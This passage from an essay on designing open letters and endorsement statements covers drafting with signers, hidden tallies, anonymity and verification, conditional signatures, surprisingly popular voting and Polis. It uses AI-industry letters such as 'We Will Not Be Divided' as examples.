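The organisers also knew that one more name might seem pointless. Using numbers they labelled as invented, they divided the statement's total effect by the 100 to 300 people they hoped would sign, and concluded that each signature still had a substantial effect. But this average can mislead. If newspapers ignore any list shorter than 100, the fortieth name on a list that stops at 60 has no effect on newspaper readers. The organisers partly recognised this, since they expected the list to end up either below about 100 names or above about 300. For a researcher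 deciding whether to sign, the average therefore matters less than whether the list is likely to grow long enough for people to notice it.

### Ask first, draft afterwards

A commenter under the list of reasons thought that the organisers had brought many of the refusals on themselves by writing a sentence and then e-mailing it to researchers, because researchers want a text that is literally true, while organisers think about how the public will hear it. The commenter advised them to ask the most important potential signers what kind of statement they would sign before writing anything. The organisers could then draft a text that already had some support, and expect several rounds of changes.

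The commenter believed that the Center for AI Safety had worked this way in 2023. Another user compared the method to how scientific bodies write position statements, revising them until no signer has a major objection. A third had been quietly passing around the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement before its release, and thought the institute had secured some of the major signers before most people saw it.

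This would have addressed several of the reasons in the table, since a researcher who objects to "permanent" or to a missing clause can say so while the text can still be changed. It wouldn't have helped people who fear exposure. It also gives the first people consulted a veto, and if each of them removes the phrase she likes least, the published sentence may be too mild to surprise anyone. The third commenter therefore saw a place for what Bagiński and Buteau were doing, which was persuading people who already supported a text in private to support it in public.

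The order of work also affects how to read the result. If organisers write a text to suit 50 researchers, those researchers' signatures are almost guaranteed. Signatures from people the organisers never consulted are better evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

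## Design choices that change what an endorsement shows

Organisers who consult potential signers before drafting can get a text that more people accept. Organisers also decide when to reveal the count, whether people can record disagreement, and whether signers must give their names. A design that measures opinion well may do little to encourage nervous supporters, and vice versa.

### Hiding the tally until everyone has answered

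Suppose the association privately asks its 300 members whether the standard test works, and 200 say no. It publishes that figure and asks again, and 240 say no. The 40 who switched may have had good reason to defer to their colleagues, but they added no new evidence about the test. If the organiser publishes only the second figure, readers can't tell how many members reached that conclusion on their own. *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) tests the wisdom of the crowd only on the first round of answers because later answers are no longer independent.

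Hiding the tally also prevents the copying that left long public sequences barely more reliable than one person. But a critic who is afraid to go first will see no names and keep waiting. The association could poll its members privately, publish the result and then open a letter for named signatures. That might take weeks, and people trying to influence a negotiation may have only days.

### Asking for probabilities on separate claims

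A letter opposing a factory test might claim both that the test misses faults and that factories should stop using it. Asking members about each claim separately shows which one they reject. The organiser also has to publish how many accept both, because the separate totals don't determine that number. If 60 percent of members accept each claim, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could accept both.

For the factual claim, she can ask for a probability, such as the chance that the test misses more than one faulty product in ten. She should then publish the full distribution of answers, because an average of 50 percent could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the members say 5 percent and the other half 95. The claim about what factories should do is partly a value judgment, so a scale of support suits it better than a probability.

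More people abandon longer questionnaires. If a tenth of the remaining respondents give up at each of five questions, only 59 percent finish. Five sets of probabilities are also harder to report than one sentence with 200 names, which matters if the organiser wants a minister to remember the result.

### Publishing disagreement, abstention and the number invited

Suppose the association invites all 300 members to vote on banning the test. Of these, 130 agree, 50 disagree, 30 say they don't know and 90 don't reply. A letter with 130 names would show only that at least 43 percent of members support a ban. The full figures also set a maximum of 220 members, or 73 percent, which is the total if all 90 who didn't reply support a ban. Publishing these figures prevents opponents from counting every missing name as a vote against, and supporters from claiming the silent members without saying so.

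To publish these figures, the organiser needs a list of everyone who could vote, which a profession may have but an internet forum usually doesn't. Publishing them also gives her opponents publicity, since a journalist may write about the 50 who disagreed. She will be tempted to withhold an embarrassing result, so readers have more reason to trust a poll if she promised in advance to publish the result whatever it was.

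### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the US Defense Department was pressing AI companies to let the military use their systems for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse too. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

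The signers described a coordination problem and tried to solve it with common knowledge. They accused the government of making each company afraid that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes them as writing, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The blogger Reece (2026) quotes the next line, which gives their aim as "shared understanding and solidarity".

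The list could solve only part of that problem, because employees don't decide which contracts their companies sign. A Google executive who read it learned that some of OpenAI's staff would object to a deal, but not whether Altman would make one. Altman told employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

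The letter had just over 200 signers on its first Thursday evening and more than 450 when Engadget wrote about it. In South Korea, *우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026) reported 957 signers on 4 March. Almost 400 of the signers at the time of Engadget's article worked for Google, whose parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, so about 0.2 percent of the parent company's employees had signed. As with other letters, readers can infer very little from this about the views of employees who didn't sign.

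### What anonymity gains and costs

When Engadget counted, about half of the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had withheld their names. Without that option, the list might have been half as long, or slightly longer if some of them had signed openly instead. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier" also stayed anonymous. The share may be lower because company leaders signed that letter, whereas the staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" were asking their employers to turn down a powerful customer.

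Letting signers hide their names also protects people who refuse to sign. If half the signers are anonymous, a manager can't tell whether someone whose name is missing refused, whereas a manager could have with the 2023 OpenAI staff letter.

But readers can't judge what an anonymous signer knows. "Google employee" could mean a senior researcher or someone who sells advertising. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. A judge or journalist can look up what Dean has worked on and decide how much weight to give him. The brief had far fewer names than the letter, but a reader learns more from each one.

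Anonymous signers can't easily find each other either. After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI, one supporter pointed out that most academics would never work with Hinton or Hassabis, and that it would help them more to know who had signed at their own university. Coworker.org, a petition site for employees, allows pseudonyms, but its page *Technical Support and Privacy* describes workers' willingness to stand up openly as a key part of success.

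A high share of anonymous signatures may be a sign that people are afraid to sign publicly, though some will choose anonymity out of habit. The EA Forum post *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* argues that if people are right to hide behind throwaway accounts, the community should fix whatever makes them afraid. An organiser could apply the same reasoning to anonymous signatures.

A named signer also has to guess at risks that may change later. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had been normal until the week before. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI employees endorsed by signing "Pacing the Frontier". Whatever the reasons for the firings, the employees who signed by name in July could not take their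 names back.

### Checking signers without exposing them

An anonymous signature is weak evidence unless someone has checked that the signer exists and belongs to the group. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" verified that all signers were current employees of the two companies, and promised to delete anonymous signers' data within 24 hours. Deletion limits what a hacker could steal or a court could demand, but it also makes a later audit impossible and duplicate signatures harder to catch. Keeping only a scrambled version of each work e-mail address wouldn't be safe, because anyone with a staff directory could scramble every address in it the same way and look for matches.

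The organisers disclosed errors on the letter's site. Readers depend more on such disclosures when signatories can be anonymous. A famous scientist added to a named list by mistake will probably complain, but nobody outside can spot a false entry that gives no name.

Most verification methods involve a trade-off between certainty and privacy. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* lets researchers sign by logging in through ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher an identifier, or by using a single-use e-mail link that expires after 20 minutes. Both methods produce a public signature, but the organisers delete the full e-mail address after a short moderation period. Using a link sent to a work address is good evidence of employment, but the employer may be able to see that the e-mail arrived.

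Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes checking a visitor's internet address instead. Large organisations own well-known blocks of addresses, so a visit from an Apple address suggests the person is on Apple's network. A guest using the office Wi-Fi might also pass this check, and an employee working from home might fail it.

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust an organiser. In principle, a member can prove that she belongs to a group and hasn't voted before without revealing which member she is. *Wispy* is a protocol for anonymous polls and messages on the app Signal, with tools for moderators to deal with abuse. Somebody still has to decide who gets into the group.

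Checking signatures takes time, and the delay lost the 2023 extinction statement some goodwill. One supporter complained that new signatures had stopped appearing at least a day before the announcement, so people he had persuaded to sign couldn't find their names. Someone helping the organisers replied that names were still going up, but that staff had to decide who was notable enough to list, and some submissions looked fake even after the e-mail check. Some signers had also overlooked the verification e-mail until the organisers made it more noticeable.

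The supporter's main worry was that public attention would drop quickly. Signatures awaiting verification can't encourage others to sign, so slow checks can stall a list even when plenty of people support it. At least one open-letter platform now asks signers to help verify each other, which lets checking capacity grow with the list but means that the checkers all want the list to look impressive.

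### Conditional signatures

Conditional signatures, which count or become visible only if enough other people sign, are a form of assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same arrangement when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose an organiser promises to publish a letter's names only after 50 people have signed. The critic from the annual meeting, who stood to gain 4 in enough company and lose 6 without it, had to be more than 60 percent sure of company before she spoke. If 49 other signers are enough company for her, the conditional letter removes the loss. With a probability q that the letter reaches its target, signing is now worth

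4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q,

which is positive however small q is, as long as she trusts the organiser to keep the names secret until then.

With a fixed target of 50 signatures, someone who wants 80 companions won't sign, and someone who needs only ten may have to wait for no reason. The organiser could instead let each signer set a personal minimum and publish the largest list that meets the minimum of everyone on it. Suppose 20 people want a list of at least 10 names, another 20 want at least 30, and a third 20 want at least 70. The organiser can publish the first 40 names but not all 60, because the last 20 people agreed only to a list of at least 70. In Granovetter's example of a crowd with only one rioter, this method would have brought in all 100 people at once.

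If only 31 people sign before the deadline, the organiser should delete the names and tell the signers that the letter failed. She can't lower the target to 30, since each person agreed to be one of at least 50. She can ask them to accept a lower target, but any refusals will shorten the list further.

Deciding whether to announce the 31 is harder. Publishing the figure would show isolated critics that they have some company, but it would also reveal that the letter fell short, and potential signers may conclude that the next attempt will fail too. Silence avoids this but misleads outsiders. If ten groups circulate conditional letters and two reach their targets, the public hears only about those two.

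A leak would expose the 31 signers, which is what they had tried to prevent. An opponent could also expose them by adding 19 false signatures to reach the threshold. Conditional letters therefore need stricter verification than ordinary ones.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variant called the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays people who pledged if the target is missed. This gives them a reason to pledge even when they expect failure. Paying people to sign a statement of belief is a worse idea, since the money would also attract people who don't believe the statement.

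### The surprisingly popular answer

Organisers can also ask people to predict how everyone else will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses these predictions to find the right answer when most people are wrong.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it as a large historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students answered no. On average, the group predicted that 23 percent would. "No" was therefore more popular than the group expected, so the method selects it even though it lost the vote.

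People who know about Harrisburg tend to realise that others don't, so they predict that most will say yes. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Both predictions push the expected number of yes votes above the actual one.

Prelec and colleagues show with a model that a vote can't always identify the right answer, even if people also state how confident they are. The table gives two questions for which ideal respondents produce the same votes and the same confidence, but the right answers differ. One question asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

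| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular, and correct, answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but 14 percent for general knowledge. For a painting worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that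 shared knowledge repeatedly, once for each professional. The method needed only about a quarter of the votes to choose the higher price.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extended the idea to ranking four items, such as films. Combining votes with predictions worked significantly better than chance, even when each alone was no better than guessing.

Predicting the future has proved harder. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the method's predictions with those of a majority vote for American football, the 2018 midterm elections and basketball.

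| Who predicted what | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

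The method did slightly better among people who had shown they knew the subject and clearly worse among those who only said they did. Most of these gaps are only a few games or races. Forecasts from the statistics site FiveThirtyEight beat the method in all three studies. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the method did worse than a majority vote at combining language models' answers.

The method also relies on people not answering strategically, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out. A campaigner who wants "yes" to win can predict very few yes votes, which makes the actual yes vote look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out more common than predicted. An answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so "no" in the Philadelphia question would score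 ln(33/23), or about 0.36. Under the theory's assumptions, answering honestly gets the best score.

### Using predictions to detect pluralistic ignorance

Asking members for both their own view and their prediction of everyone else's can reveal that a community misjudges its own beliefs. If 67 percent of members reject the standard test but members predict that only 40 percent will, publishing both figures shows them that most reject it and that they had underestimated how many do. The survey of NLP researchers worked this way. The organiser has to collect the predictions before anyone sees a tally, or people will repeat the tally.

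However, she shouldn't assume the surprisingly popular answer is true. If critics of the test keep quiet, members may underestimate how many there are, which would make "the test doesn't work" surprisingly popular whether or not it is true. The NLP researchers who underestimated how many colleagues found most published work dubious may have lacked others' private knowledge of bad research, or may just have rarely heard criticism.

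People's tendency to guess near 50 percent also biases the method towards the majority. If they predict 60 percent whenever the truth is 80, the majority view will always be more popular than predicted, and the method will confirm whatever most people already think. Prelec and colleagues accept that uninformed predictions have this effect but consider it harmless, since the result is then no worse than an ordinary vote. However, an organiser could mistake the result for a second, independent confirmation of the majority view.

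### Finding statements that opposing groups accept

In Polis, an open-source polling tool, participants write short statements themselves instead of responding to a fixed text. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements but can't reply to them. The software records the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters.

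To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each cluster that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. Suppose one cluster has 80 people and another has 20:

| Statement | Larger cluster agrees | Smaller cluster agrees | Everyone together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test should be banned this year | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| The association should publish all trial results | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |

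A simple count ranks the ban first, but Polis ranks publishing the results higher because it multiplies the agreement rates of the clusters, so a statement that one cluster rejects can't score high. An organiser could use the statements that Polis ranks highly as the first draft of a letter.

In 2015 a Taiwanese consultation called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants began in opposing camps but found shared ground on points such as insurance and fair treatment of drivers, and the government drew on the results when it wrote its rules. There was no comparison group, so an ordinary consultation followed by negotiation might have produced a similar result.

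The map also has weaknesses. Participants choose to take part, so a campaign can recruit supporters and create or enlarge a cluster. The software divides people into groups even when their views form a continuum, and a two-dimensional map can hide a disagreement that cuts across the groups. Statements submitted late may get too few votes to judge. The statement with the highest product can also be one that nobody ever disputed, such as that tests should be reliable. A letter making that statement would be easy to sign, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.
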